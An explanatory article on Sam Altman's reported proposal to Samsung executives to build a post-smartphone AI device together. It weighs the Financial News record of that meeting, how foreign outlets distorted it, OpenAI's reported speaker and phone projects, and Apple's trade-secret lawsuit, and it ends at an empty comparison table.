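# Sam Altman's proposal that Samsung and OpenAI build a post-smartphone AI device together

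## What were OpenAI and Samsung already doing together?

OpenAI is the American company behind ChatGPT. Samsung is a South Korean business group whose best-known member, Samsung Electronics, makes both memory chips and Galaxy phones. On October 31, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met privately with about 50 Samsung executives. According to a record that the South Korean daily Financial News published eleven days later, he told them he wanted to work with Samsung to build a successor to the smartphone. By then the two companies had been announcing joint plans for thirteen months, but those plans concerned memory chips, data centres and office software.

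Samsung is a group of several firms. Samsung Electronics, chaired by Lee Jae-yong (known in English as Jay Y. Lee), has two large divisions. Device Solutions makes chips, and Device eXperience (DX) makes phones, televisions and home appliances. Samsung SDS sells cloud and other computing services to businesses, Samsung Heavy Industries builds ships, and Samsung C&T is a construction and trading company. Other affiliates work in finance and biotechnology. A promise from the chip division doesn't commit the phone division, so what "a partnership with Samsung" means depends on which firm or division signed it.

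The relationship centres on memory. An AI processor can only work as fast as data reaches it from DRAM, the working memory that phones and personal computers also need. The most powerful AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a costly form of DRAM made by stacking chips and mounting the stack beside the processor. Few companies can make it. According to market figures in TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*, Samsung took 39.4% of DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and its Korean rival SK hynix took 24.9%; together they take 83% of HBM revenue. *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) reported that by the end of October Samsung had sold all the HBM it expects to make in 2027. SK hynix said its production through 2029 was effectively accounted for, though that includes volumes still under negotiation as well as firm contracts. "Customers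 are requesting more than twice the volume we can supply," its head of HBM sales told analysts. The research firm TrendForce expects the average HBM price to rise 121% in 2027, partly because buyers are moving to a more expensive generation of the chips. Buyers in that market want long-standing relationships with sellers, which is why the heads of AI companies keep flying to Korea.

### The October 2025 letter of intent

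On October 1, 2025, Samsung (2025) announced a letter of intent between OpenAI and four of the group's companies: Samsung Electronics, Samsung SDS, Samsung C&T and Samsung Heavy Industries. Lee and Altman attended the signing in Seoul. The letter was mainly about supplying Stargate, OpenAI's programme of very large data centres. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Forms Comprehensive Partnership with OpenAI, Supports 'Stargate Project' and More* dates the programme to January 2025, when OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank said they would spend $500 billion on it over four years.

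Companies sign a letter of intent to record what they plan to do before they negotiate contracts. It usually doesn't oblige them to buy, sell or build anything, though they can make particular clauses binding, such as one on confidentiality. The public announcements of this letter give no price, no delivery dates and no quantity for Samsung alone.

They do contain one large number, 900,000 wafers of DRAM a month. (A wafer is the silicon disc that a factory processes and cuts into chips.) The two companies described it differently. Samsung presented it as OpenAI's demand, "projected to reach up to" that level, and promised to "contribute toward meeting this need". OpenAI (2025), announcing the deal the same day, presented it as a goal for the suppliers. Samsung and SK hynix together planned to expand production, "targeting" 900,000 wafer starts a month (a start is a wafer that enters the production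 line). A year later Jie called the figure a production target and not a binding order, which fits both texts. The figure was therefore not an order placed with Samsung, and Samsung was not meant to supply all of it.

It is unclear how much memory Samsung has delivered since then. In June 2026 OpenAI wrote only that Samsung Electronics "is working with OpenAI to supply" advanced memory. Korean reports of Samsung's statement on October 31 differ in one verb. 황 (2026) wrote in *삼성 사장단, 샘 올트먼과 ‘AI 혁신’ 간담회... “전사 AX 추진 가속*, on the news site Insight, that Samsung had been carrying out the supply, while 박 (2026) wrote in *삼성 사장단 50명 만난 샘 올트먼…이재용의 'AI 경영' 속도*, on iNews24, that Samsung had been pursuing it. Neither report gives a volume.

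The other three affiliates also had roles in the letter. Samsung SDS was to help design, build and run Stargate data centres, under what Samsung called a "potential partnership". It had also signed a contract to resell OpenAI's services to Korean companies, which was the most definite item in the announcement. Samsung SDS's *Wave of Enterprise AI Adoptions Across Industries* (2026), a company statement from January, mentions "immediate project wins" after the reseller deal.

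Samsung C&T and Samsung Heavy Industries took on floating data centres. A data centre at sea needs no scarce land and costs less to cool, and Samsung also expects lower carbon emissions. But the engineering is difficult, which Samsung conceded had limited the idea's use so far. The two affiliates said they would also look into floating power plants and control centres. But OpenAI announced only that the three affiliates had agreed to "assess opportunities for additional data center capacity" in Korea, and did not mention building at sea. In October 2026 Samsung said its affiliates were still pursuing the floating centres.

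### Office software, a visit and a remark about chips

Samsung's DX division, which makes its phones, became an OpenAI customer in June 2026. After testing AI tools with 2,500 employees, it adopted three rival services at once: ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, according to Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday*. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced that the deal had been extended to every Samsung Electronics employee in Korea and every DX employee worldwide. Codex is OpenAI's AI agent for programming, a model that carries out a task in several steps by using software tools. OpenAI called the deployment one of its largest ever. Unlike the letter of intent, this was an actual contract, but it covered the tools Samsung's staff use at work, not the products Samsung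 sells.

Samsung announced that Altman would speak on June 15 at its campus in Suwon, south of Seoul, about using AI at work, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Sam Altman Visits Samsung to Meet Employees* (2026). He canceled the trip for personal reasons.

The two sides met in San Francisco the following month instead. Lee had travelled there for a July 24 AI summit with South Korea's president and the heads of Nvidia, Broadcom, OpenAI and Anthropic. The president's policy chief said afterwards that Korean and foreign companies had agreed to pursue joint projects, including a $950 billion semiconductor partnership (Nguyen, 2026, *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains*). That sum covers many companies, and the statement does not break it down. Altman told the summit that "this incredible AI revolution" would not have happened without Korea (NVIDIA, *At AI Summit,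 South Korea Outlines Its AI Future*).

Lee visited OpenAI's headquarters on the morning of July 25. OpenAI had announced the meeting and its subjects in advance. *이재용-올트먼, 오픈AI 본사서 회동···AI 인프라 협력 논의* (유, 2026) lists these as HBM, DRAM, advanced foundry work (making chips to other companies' designs) and Samsung's own adoption of AI. The announced agenda did not include a consumer device. Afterwards OpenAI released a photograph but no account of the talks, so the Korean press's descriptions of the conversation are informed guesses. *Lee Jae-yong Meets with Altman at OpenAI Headquarters* (Song, 2026) more or less acknowledges this by writing of what "industry observers believe".

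On September 9, Harrison Kim, who runs OpenAI's Korean office, told a press conference in Seoul that one of the areas of most progress with Samsung Electronics was "joint production and research on the next-generation chips we are developing". He did not elaborate. The next day his office said that he had been referring to the existing relationship, including the letter of intent, and added, "We have nothing new to announce on this front." Samsung said it could not confirm information about customers. These statements come from Yang's Reuters report, *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation*.

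Samsung's possible share of that work is unclear. In June, OpenAI had shown its first in-house chip, Jalapeno. It designed the chip with the American firm Broadcom for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' questions, and said that Taiwan's TSMC would manufacture it. That leaves Samsung without the most obvious role, manufacturing, at least for the first chip. Samsung could supply the memory that sits beside the processor, or join memory and processor in one package, a skill it had advertised to OpenAI in the 2025 announcement. It could also manufacture a later chip. Kim's words fit any of these roles, though his office's correction makes the more modest readings likelier. In every case the chips are for OpenAI's computing, and Kim did not connect them with a phone or a wearable.

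### The October 31 meeting, as Samsung announced it

After the earlier trip was cancelled, Altman arrived in Korea on the evening of Friday, October 30. He met the Samsung executives on Saturday at the group's Human Resources Development Center in Yongin, south of Seoul. Samsung issued a statement the same day, and Korean media were reporting it by 2 p.m.

Samsung described the occasion as a management seminar. About 50 heads of affiliates in electronics, finance and biotechnology took part, under the theme "The Next 10 Years Shaped by AI: The Enterprise's Choice". They discussed AI's direction, the new markets it might open, how it would change decision-making and what skills executives would need, according to 박's report on the statement. Altman said publicly that adopting AI would not by itself keep a company ahead. The Korea Times' *Samsung execs meet Open AI's Sam Altman to discuss AI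 transformation* (2026) summarizes his view as being that an advantage comes from using AI to move faster and make better products than competitors.

Before Altman's guest lecture, the executives had a practical lesson in generative AI, their second since June. They learned to gather scattered management documents into a personal "knowledge store" and consult it when making decisions. The lesson is part of a much larger programme that began with the heads of Samsung's affiliates, went on to about 2,300 executives and is due to reach every Samsung employee by February 2027.

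The guest list suggests there was other business to discuss. Jun Young-hyun, who heads Samsung's chip division, attended with Song Yong-ho, who runs the division's AI centre. A Chinese report, 东方财富网's *OpenAI CEO到访三星 会谈约50名高管 存储芯片及AI基础设施合作是重点* (2026), adds Roh Tae-moon, the head of the phone division. His presence would matter a good deal for a proposal about devices, but the report is second-hand, and the fuller Korean accounts of Samsung's statement do not name him. *샘 올트먼 오픈AI CEO, 삼성·SK 회동…AI·반도체 협력 강화* (박, 2026) lists OpenAI's vice-president for hardware, Richard Ho, its chief people officer and two executives responsible for business in Asia.

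On the same Saturday, Altman also had lunch in Seoul with SK Group chairman Chey Tae-won and executives of SK hynix and SK Telecom, though reports disagree about whether he saw Samsung or SK first. Han (2026) noted in *Sam Altman* that he had also met both groups in July, seeing Chey the day before Lee. Neither side published what was said at the lunch. Altman needs memory chips, and Samsung and SK hynix are the two big Korean makers, so it made sense to see both in one day. TechRadar treated the weekend as a probable push for more supply, but noted that neither Samsung nor OpenAI had announced a new memory deal.

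The published reports of Samsung's statement don't mention a device. The closest they come is a phrase about new markets and business opportunities, which could cover almost anything. *삼성, 챗GPT 샘 올트먼과 'AI 혁신' 간담회…전사 AX 추진 가속* (황, 2026), a short item from the news agency News1, reports that the statement described future work with OpenAI in terms of memory supply and data centres. Financial News ran that item on its website eleven days before it published a very different account of the same meeting. The only gadget in the early coverage was a $230 keypad with 13 keys for controlling Codex, which Altman gave to Song and others as a present.

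The absence of the device proposal from Samsung's statement is weak evidence against the later report. Samsung wrote the statement for release within hours of a closed session, and a company has little reason to publicise a guest's suggestion before forming a view on it. But nothing Samsung announced that day supports the account of the proposal, so the case for it depends on the record Financial News obtained.

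## What did Altman propose, and how do we know?

Financial News made the proposal public at 5:30 p.m. on November 11, 2026, in an article marked "exclusive". The article, *샘 올트먼 "삼성과 포스트 스마트폰 만들고 싶다"* ("Sam Altman: 'I want to make a post-smartphone with Samsung'") (임 and 박, 2026), quoted answers that Altman gave to Samsung's executives after the main part of the October 31 meeting. Financial News's account of that session is the only known source for the proposal.

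The article combines quotations from Altman, the paper's interpretation of them, and background about OpenAI's plans. Much of the later confusion arose because other outlets didn't distinguish between these. Altman presumably spoke English, so the Korean quotations are themselves translations, and English versions of them have been translated twice.

### Altman's answers about devices

Altman said he wanted to make "a joint device" with Samsung "in close cooperation". The article quotes nothing else from him about Samsung's part. 임 and 박 call this a proposal, but they don't say what prompted it. If an executive had asked whether he would like to work with Samsung on hardware, he could hardly have said no politely as a guest. The remark would mean more if he had raised the idea himself. The Korean verb ending expresses a wish and could equally be translated as "I want to" or "I would like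 to".

According to the article, his next answer came after the executives asked what kind of device he thought would become an "AI companion". He replied that it would be "the next version of the smartphone". He wanted a device in which AI, rather than apps, would take the initiative in reaching into and managing people's physical and virtual lives, while getting in the way as little as possible.

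Altman is describing a proactive assistant, which offers help or acts without being asked. On a phone, the user decides what needs doing and opens the right app. In Altman's version, the AI would make at least some of those decisions. It is unclear how many, because "managing" could mean anything from reminding someone about a train to buying the ticket.

The last part of the answer is hard to translate. The Korean phrase could describe a device that seldom interrupts, or one that people barely notice physically. Altman had made a similar point in public when he compared the device to a beautiful cabin by a lake, which gave TechRadar's *Sam Altman wants his AI device to feel like sitting in the…* its title. The article objects that a device has to know a great deal about its owner to respond to their situation, and that the more it knows, the more it can intrude. Altman's recorded answer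 doesn't address that tension.

He also said that next-generation devices would "bring in information from the physical world". In that remark he was talking about coming devices in general, and he didn't mention cameras, microphones or location, or say that the joint device would work this way. The Korean article also contains nothing about a device making suggestions based on its surroundings. A retelling that includes such suggestions combines this remark with his earlier one about AI taking the initiative. That is a reasonable guess at what Altman has in mind, but he isn't on record as saying it.

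OpenAI has a commercial reason to want this information from its own hardware, according to the former Apple executive Tony Fadell. He argues that privacy rules prevent OpenAI from reading data about a user's context on the iPhone, and that a companion gadget would let the company collect it directly (Edwards, 2026, *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device*). Altman did not give the Samsung executives this reason.

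Altman immediately cautioned that society must manage the privacy problems and excessive dependence on AI that such a device could bring. The article does not quote him committing OpenAI to address these risks or asking Samsung to do so.

In his last recorded remark about hardware, Altman told Samsung he thought AI glasses would be excellent for personal productivity. But he said it makes him uncomfortable when the other person looks at something else during a conversation, because it feels as though technology has come between people. Tom's Guide's *I find it very uncomfortable talking to people with a camera* and TechRadar's *Sam Altman says camera-equipped smart glasses make him 'very uncomfortable'* report a similar complaint he had made in public, though that one was about facing a camera and a light rather than the wearer's attention.

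That opinion was awkward for Samsung, which was about to sell its own first glasses. They have cameras, microphones and voice control through Google's Gemini, and US pre-orders opened on November 12, according to Βλαχάκης (2026), in *Ο Sam Altman θέλει να φτιάξει συσκευή AI μαζί με τη Samsung*. Twelve days earlier, Altman had told Samsung's leaders that he disliked this kind of product.

### Most of the advice was about running Samsung

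A little over half of the article is not about devices. Altman told the executives to "go all-in" on AI. He argued that using AI as a tool to help employees raises productivity two- or threefold, while handing it whole processes could raise a company's productivity as much as a hundredfold. The article gives no measurements to support either figure.

Altman used OpenAI as his example, saying that for three months its employees had been entering their priorities and leaving the AI to gather the context and do the work. He said that when someone asks Codex for more staff, it now requires proof of why the job can't be done. He compared the moment to the arrival of mobile computing, when companies that moved first survived and most of those a year or two late were pushed out. He warned that within three to five years, a company not built on AI would be unable to compete.

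Altman had a commercial motive, since Samsung Electronics was already buying ChatGPT and Codex for its staff. The article is also evidently a selection, and so only a rough guide to how the session went. 임 and 박 report that executives asked about the biggest bottleneck in expanding AI and about handling pressure for profits while investing, but they print no answer to either question. A newspaper choosing what to print would favour a new gadget over management advice. Even so, the newspaper describes the session as mainly meant to improve the judgment and execution of the executives leading Samsung's AI transformation.

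A companion exclusive, published about an hour later, supports the same reading. Financial News titled its series of reports "OpenAI, a love call to Samsung"; "love call" is a Korean expression for an eager approach from a would-be partner. The exclusive's headline says that after meeting Altman the executives wrote messages by hand resolving to carry out the "great AI transformation", though this wording suggests they were resolving to reorganise their companies.

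### What Financial News added

The idea of a challenge to Apple comes from the article's second sentence. According to that sentence, OpenAI is preparing a next-generation AI device, and Altman's remark "is interpreted as" showing a desire to produce it jointly with Samsung and challenge Apple's dominance. The article doesn't say whose interpretation this is. Korean reporters often use this construction for their own analysis, and a careful Korean reader would probably take it that way. The article doesn't mention Apple anywhere else, including in Altman's quoted answers.

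In the same sentence, 임 and 박 also infer that the joint device Altman spoke of is the one OpenAI already has under way. They may be right, but Altman's quoted remarks don't establish it. He could have meant a later product, or no particular product.

The headline goes further and puts "post-smartphone" inside the quotation marks. In the article's text, Altman speaks separately of "a joint device" and "the next version of the smartphone", while "post-smartphone" is the paper's term for the era that technology companies are preparing for. A second companion exclusive quotes him in its headline as wanting to make "an AI device" with Samsung. The paper published these three wordings of the same idea on one day, which shows how loosely it uses quotation marks in headlines.

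According to the article, OpenAI aims to release its device next year, and it will most likely be a screenless smart speaker smaller than a palm. The article names no source for this, and the Korean word for "most likely" marks it as an expectation. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had been less specific, describing a "family of devices" that was "coming soon" without giving a release date, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Not just one*.

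임 and 박 write that Altman formed what their paper calls an "AI alliance" with Samsung by coming to Korea repeatedly in 2026, but the claim of repeated visits seems wrong. 박, writing in the trade daily ETNews, called the October trip Altman's first to Seoul in a year. The Asia Business Daily reported that the cancelled June visit would have been his first of 2026, and the July meeting with Samsung's chairman was in San Francisco. The paper may have turned repeated meetings into repeated visits. This doesn't affect the quotations, but it is a reason to check the article's unattributed claims before repeating them.

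### How the story changed abroad

The foreign technology press had no news of a device before November 11. On the day of the meeting, the Samsung news site SamMobile described it as a trip to secure memory. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman meets with 50 Samsung executives to discuss AI* (Farooqui, 2026) opened with everyone chasing Samsung for chips. The same site picked up the Korean exclusive about seven and a half hours after it appeared. *Sam Altman shared his vision of 'the next version of the smartphone'* (Matei, 2026) noted that the full scope of the conversation was unknown, a caveat that other versions of the story did not always include.

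Matei's summary also changes the wording slightly. It says Altman believes the next version of the smartphone "will be a true AI companion", but in the Korean text "companion" is the executives' word and "true" doesn't appear. The meaning is roughly the same, though the summary makes Altman seem to promise a companion, when he had been asked to predict which device would become one.

The wish to make something together changed much more. On November 12 the Spanish outlet Qué! published *Sam Altman busca en Samsung la fábrica del sucesor del smartphone* (2026), whose headline says Altman is looking to Samsung for the "factory" of the smartphone's successor. Its summary says he wants Samsung to manufacture OpenAI's first device, a screenless speaker meant to replace the mobile phone in 2027.

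Almost every part of that claim has a source somewhere in the Korean article, but no sentence there puts them together. The speaker and the 2027 target come from the unattributed background. The idea that Samsung would help produce OpenAI's existing device comes from the paper's interpretation, and the successor to the smartphone comes from Altman's answer about companions. Combining them changed Samsung from a possible partner into a contractor and made the speaker's release date the date for replacing the phone.

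Another Spanish-language account kept closer to the proposal but attributed a claim to Altman that the Korean article does not. In *Sam Altman (OpenAI) quiere que Samsung le ayude a crear el sucesor*, published on the site Hipertextual, Miranda (2026) wrote that Altman had hinted at the meeting about OpenAI's first product, a small screenless speaker, and took this as confirmation of earlier rumours. The speaker was an expectation in the press, and presenting it as Altman's disclosure made it seem confirmed.

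Miranda also changed the passage about OpenAI's internal use of AI. In the Korean version, Altman says that OpenAI has adopted AI throughout its own work, but in Miranda's version he says that OpenAI has begun integrating AI agents into various companies.

Retellings differed on whether they presented the proposal as a move against Apple, although all the quotations came from the same session. On November 12 the Russian site 3DNews put that interpretation in its headline. Miranda connected the proposal to Apple's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets and wrote that Altman needed an ally in his mission to replace the iPhone. Βλαχάκης, who retold SamMobile's article on the Greek site Techblog, didn't mention Apple.

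Neither Miranda nor Βλαχάκης mentions Altman's reservations about privacy, over-reliance or glasses. Miranda supposes that Altman probably said nothing to Samsung about the dangers of autonomous agents. That may be true, but the article omits two other risks he raised. Βλαχάκης describes Samsung's new glasses without mentioning that Altman had just told the company such things made him uncomfortable. The Greek account is otherwise the more careful of the two, and Βλαχάκης states plainly that the device's form and Samsung's answer are unknown. However, it credits "Korean media", which makes one newspaper's exclusive sound like several reports.

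### How far to trust the record

All these articles count as one piece of evidence. Matei and Miranda weren't present when Altman made the proposal, and their agreement with Financial News shows only that they relied on it.

The Korean paper says it obtained the contents of the question-and-answer session. It doesn't say whether it had a recording, a transcript or somebody's notes, which would not be equally reliable. Notes taken through an interpreter, for example, could preserve the gist of an answer but get "joint", "want" or "manage" slightly wrong. The paper also doesn't identify its source. The companion story about handwritten messages suggests someone on Samsung's side, since OpenAI would be less likely to have the messages, but that is only an inference. A source inside Samsung might have reasons to portray OpenAI as the one seeking the partnership.

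Two details make the record more credible. The advice on reorganisation is consistent with the remarks about AI and competition that The Korea Times reported on the day of the meeting. Someone inventing quotations to flatter Samsung would also have been unlikely to include the remark about glasses.

Most of what Altman reportedly said about devices fits his public statements. In January 2025, he had told the Japanese daily Nikkei that OpenAI was developing a dedicated AI device to replace smartphones, with voice control as the key, according to Asiae's *Altman*.

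The record's consistency with Altman's public statements does little to confirm its new claim, that he wants to build a device with Samsung. His hopes for a successor to the phone were already public, so that part of the record would have been easy to reconstruct. None of his public statements supports the claim about Samsung.

The idea wasn't new in Korea. Twenty-one months before the exclusive, *Samsung, OpenAI, Softbank chiefs convene in Seoul to discuss AI partnership* (Jo, 2025) reported local speculation that Altman and Samsung's chairman might discuss producing an AI device together. This could be a sign that the companies had been considering the idea for some time, but it also means that Korean reporters were already inclined to interpret a friendly remark as a proposal.

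Altman probably did say he wanted to make a device with Samsung. A newspaper quoted him directly, alongside other answers that are in character, and about 50 executives could have recognised a fabrication. It is far less certain how seriously he meant it. He was answering questions from a group that included the heads of finance and biotechnology businesses, who would have no part in building a phone. Companies don't usually open hardware negotiations that way, though he could have been repeating something he had already raised in private.

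### Samsung's answer and the missing terms

The article contains no comment from Samsung or OpenAI, and neither company is known to have confirmed or denied the proposal since. Their silence doesn't settle much, since both had reasons not to discuss a closed meeting. 임 and 박 don't report any reply from Samsung, only that attention is turning to whether Samsung Electronics will take part.

No source reports what the device would look like, what it would cost or when it would go on sale; the 2027 target is for OpenAI's own product. It is also unknown which company would design the device, own the technology, write the operating system, brand it or keep the customer's data. The letter of intent of October 2025, though loose, gave each Samsung company a subject to work on, but nothing comparable exists for the device. Altman's word "joint" could mean an equal partnership or an arrangement in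 which Samsung supplies the memory and screen for a product that OpenAI controls.

Twelve days after the exclusive, Shaik (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's smartphone could challenge Samsung Galaxy phones* that OpenAI had reportedly picked a subsidiary of Foxconn, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, to assemble its first smartphone. That doesn't rule out a separate device with Samsung, or Samsung parts inside the phone. But if the report is right, OpenAI had chosen another company to assemble the product that would compete most directly with Samsung's phones.

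## Which devices is OpenAI building, and does the proposal match one?

OpenAI was working on hardware long before Altman spoke to Samsung's executives. Press reports describe a screenless speaker close to production and a phone at an earlier stage, and the company has also considered glasses and other wearables. Financial News inferred that the joint device was the one OpenAI was already developing, which the outlet expected to be the speaker. But "the next version of the smartphone" is an odd description of a speaker, and other companies have reportedly taken on its main manufacturing work.

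### The purchase of io

On May 21, 2025, Altman and Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, announced that OpenAI was buying io, a hardware company Ive had co-founded. TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* gives the price as $6.5 billion. Their announcement video promised a new kind of product without showing one. Lovejoy (2025), in *The io device is mysterious and important*, called the video a strong candidate for "most frustrating video of the year". Ive's design studio, LoveFrom, works with OpenAI on the devices but wasn't part of the purchase.

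Former Apple staff lead OpenAI's device work. Its chief hardware officer, Tang Tan, spent 24 years at Apple, where his last role was vice president of product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch. He then co-founded io, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026), a summary of court documents. In September 2025 the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had hired more than 20 experienced Apple employees that year, up from about ten the year before. 段's summary of the report for a Taiwanese financial news site lists specialists in hardware engineering, interface design, wearables, cameras and audio among the hires. Apple now says that more than 400 of its former employees work at OpenAI, though that total isn't limited to people building devices.

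The Information's report also said that OpenAI planned a speaker without a screen and was considering glasses, a digital voice recorder and a wearable pin. The prototypes were pocket-sized and "context-aware", meaning they would use signals from their surroundings to work out what the user was doing. Luxshare, a Chinese company that assembles products for Apple, had won the order to assemble at least one device. OpenAI was also talking to another Apple supplier, Goertek, about speaker modules.

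段 writes that people in the industry doubted OpenAI could succeed, because earlier AI gadgets had sold badly. The startup Humane launched a wearable AI pin in 2024 to little interest. A larger technology company bought Humane the following year for $116 million and discontinued the pin.

### The speaker

Most reported details of the first product come from The Information and Bloomberg, which relied on unnamed sources. OpenAI has not announced a design, price or name.

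In February 2026 The Information reported that the speaker would have a camera and go on sale in early 2027. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) summarises that report and adds that OpenAI had designed the speaker to learn about its users and their surroundings. OpenAI was also developing a smart lamp but was still only considering glasses.

In July, Bloomberg added that the speaker would have a rechargeable battery and parts that move on their own, according to *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI's first device will reportedly be a 'humanlike' rechargeable speaker* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted it to feel like ChatGPT in physical form. In August, Bloomberg reported that it would be doughnut-shaped and cost more than $300. Free Press Journal's *What Is OpenAI's First-Ever Hardware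 Device?* describes it as portable and about the size of a puck, and mentions the phrase "AI-first computer".

That phrase suggests a more ambitious product than a speaker for playing music, but the press mostly compared the device with home speakers. iClarified's headline was *OpenAI Developing Movable Smart Speaker to Challenge Apple in the Home* (2026). In *OpenAI's first device sounds more like an Alexa beater*, Wallace (2026) thought it more likely to be a rival to Amazon's voice assistant than an "iPhone killer".

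The reported dates differ partly because they refer to different events. In January 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company was "on track" to unveil its first device in the second half of the year, according to Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026). Io had hinted at the same year in a promotional video released with the acquisition. The Information reported that the speaker would come out in early 2027, which could still follow an unveiling in late 2026.

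The latest supply-chain report fits that sequence. On November 19 the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily reported that OpenAI's first AI device would start shipping at the end of 2026, and that Luxshare would be its only assembler and supply some core components. IT之家's *供应链确认OpenAI首款AI硬件年底启动出货，立讯精密等中国厂商深度参与* (2026), which relayed the report, notes that OpenAI has not officially announced the device's form. Factories usually start shipping a new product some weeks before customers can buy it, so the report is consistent with a launch in early 2027.

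Reports of this kind can be wrong. In January there were reports that OpenAI might move assembly from Luxshare to Foxconn, which would make the device in Vietnam. Luxshare issued a clarification in response, and by November it was reportedly the sole assembler. Either the plan changed twice or the January story was wrong.

OpenAI had apparently not shown the device by November 26, when Edwards wrote in Fortune that it was "not obvious what an OpenAI consumer device would look like". OpenAI then had about five weeks left to meet Lehane's target. No report from November describes a delay, and missing the target by a few weeks wouldn't by itself put a 2027 launch in doubt.

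### Apple's lawsuit

Apple's lawsuit is a more serious threat to the timetable. On July 10, 2026, Apple filed suit in federal court in San Jose, California, against OpenAI, io, Tan and Chang Liu, a former Apple engineer who had joined OpenAI in January. Apple accuses them of taking trade secrets about its product designs, components, testing, manufacturing and suppliers, and using them to help OpenAI enter the hardware market. Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, quotes an October court filing in which OpenAI said it had "no need or desire for Apple's trade secrets" and was developing "a new family of devices designed for the AI era".

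Apple asked on August 3 for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would restrict the defendants before any trial. It also alleged "misappropriation at the organizational level", saying that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

At a hearing on October 14, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction against using Apple's proprietary information. He was less sure about Apple's request to inspect every device and repository that held its secrets, which he called a "huge ask". He never had to rule on the motion because the two sides signed an agreement the next day, which he approved on October 16.

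Under the agreement, the defendants may not use or disclose Apple's confidential information or destroy evidence. They also had 14 days to submit copies of devices and accounts holding Apple information for Apple's expert to inspect. The Dispute Index points out that the agreement does not decide whether anyone took trade secrets. The agreement also doesn't stop OpenAI from selling a speaker or a phone.

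The timetable therefore depends largely on what Apple finds. If OpenAI's engineers designed the speaker without Apple's secrets, the agreement means delay and legal fees but no change to the product. If Apple finds its own work in the design, it could ask for another order, and OpenAI might have to replace a part or a manufacturing process, which would be especially disruptive with the factory about to start shipping.

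On October 28, after the agreement, the court ordered OpenAI to give Apple more details about its recruitment and its employees' use of devices and tools, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). OpenAI had already asked the judge to dismiss the whole case.

OpenAI has made a similar accusation against Apple. It says a former employee who went back to Apple sent more than a hundred confidential files about at least one unreleased device to personal accounts. It also says the employee presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple said it had found no evidence for this. Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reports that OpenAI wanted time to investigate and possibly file counterclaims. Counterclaims could lengthen the case, but they wouldn't necessarily delay a product.

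In an older lawsuit, filed in 2025, a startup called iyO sued over the name "io", which it considered too close to its own. OpenAI could avoid that problem by selling its devices under a different name.

### The evidence for a phone

The evidence that OpenAI is building a phone comes from an analyst and from people in the supply chain. In April 2026 Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities, wrote that Luxshare would be OpenAI's exclusive partner for designing and manufacturing the phone, with mass production in 2028. *OpenAI将进军手机市场* (王, 2026) lists Kuo's reasons for thinking OpenAI would want one. He argues that a company needs to control both the operating system and the hardware to offer a full AI agent service, and that a phone can continuously supply information about what its owner is doing. He also expects smartphones to remain among the best-selling personal devices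 for the foreseeable future.

By May the expected date had become earlier. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's first smartphone could launch in 2027 with help from iPhone manufacturer*, cites reports that mass production could begin as early as the first half of 2027. Kuo described a custom version of MediaTek's Dimensity 9600 processor, two additional AI processing units, and a camera system meant to help the AI understand its surroundings. He estimated that OpenAI, which has never sold a phone, would ship up to 30 million over 2027 and 2028 if development went smoothly.

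On 18 November, 王 reported that Luxshare was working with OpenAI on several products but, according to a person in the supply chain, had not taken on the phone's assembly, possibly because of how it was allocating its resources. The next day the Chinese newspaper Securities Times reported that FIH Mobile, a subsidiary of Foxconn, had won the order. The newspaper did not yet know the phone's design, the size of the order or the production schedule (第一财经, *OpenAI进军手机领域 富士康旗下富智康集团获组装订单*, 2026). The news service Cailian Press put the launch in late 2027 or 2028 and said Luxshare was still involved as a component supplier, alongside Lingyi iTech and AAC Technologies.

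The many websites that repeated the FIH story all relied on Securities Times. 王's report gives it some support, since it came from a different newspaper and explains why the job was available. Both reports conflict with Kuo's earlier description of Luxshare as the exclusive manufacturing partner. 凤凰网's *消息称OpenAI进军手机市场 富士康旗下富智康获整机组装订单* (2026) suggests that the division of work may have changed, which seems at least as likely as Kuo having been wrong from the start. Neither OpenAI nor Foxconn has confirmed the order.

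凤凰网 also points to OpenAI's job advertisements, in which the company says it is developing a new generation of AI consumer devices. The jobs include work on operating systems, cameras, manufacturing and supply chains. The advertisements are better evidence of serious hardware plans than a rumour would be, but they don't show that OpenAI is making a phone, because a speaker with a camera needs those skills too.

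OpenAI's known agreement with Foxconn doesn't identify a device either, because it does not cover consumer products. OpenAI (2025) announced in November that the two companies would work together on hardware for AI data centres, with no commitment to buy anything. The agreement gave them a working relationship a year before the phone reports.

If the reports are right, MediaTek will supply the main processor, FIH will do the final assembly, and several Chinese companies will work on components. Kuo also expects the phone to use a new generation of DRAM and fast storage, but the November reports do not name a supplier for either, or for the screen. Samsung makes all three, so it could supply them to OpenAI. That would still be ordinary supply work, though, and would hardly make the phone a joint device.

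### Comparing the candidates

Altman gave the executives no specifications, so the comparison relies on a few broad features. The table includes the companion gadget that Fadell expects, which he described to Edwards as "a stripped-out smartphone without a screen on it". It would send its sensor data through the owner's existing phone.

| Device | Screen | Portability | Sensing | Could it replace apps? | Expected date |
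|---|---|---|---|---|---|
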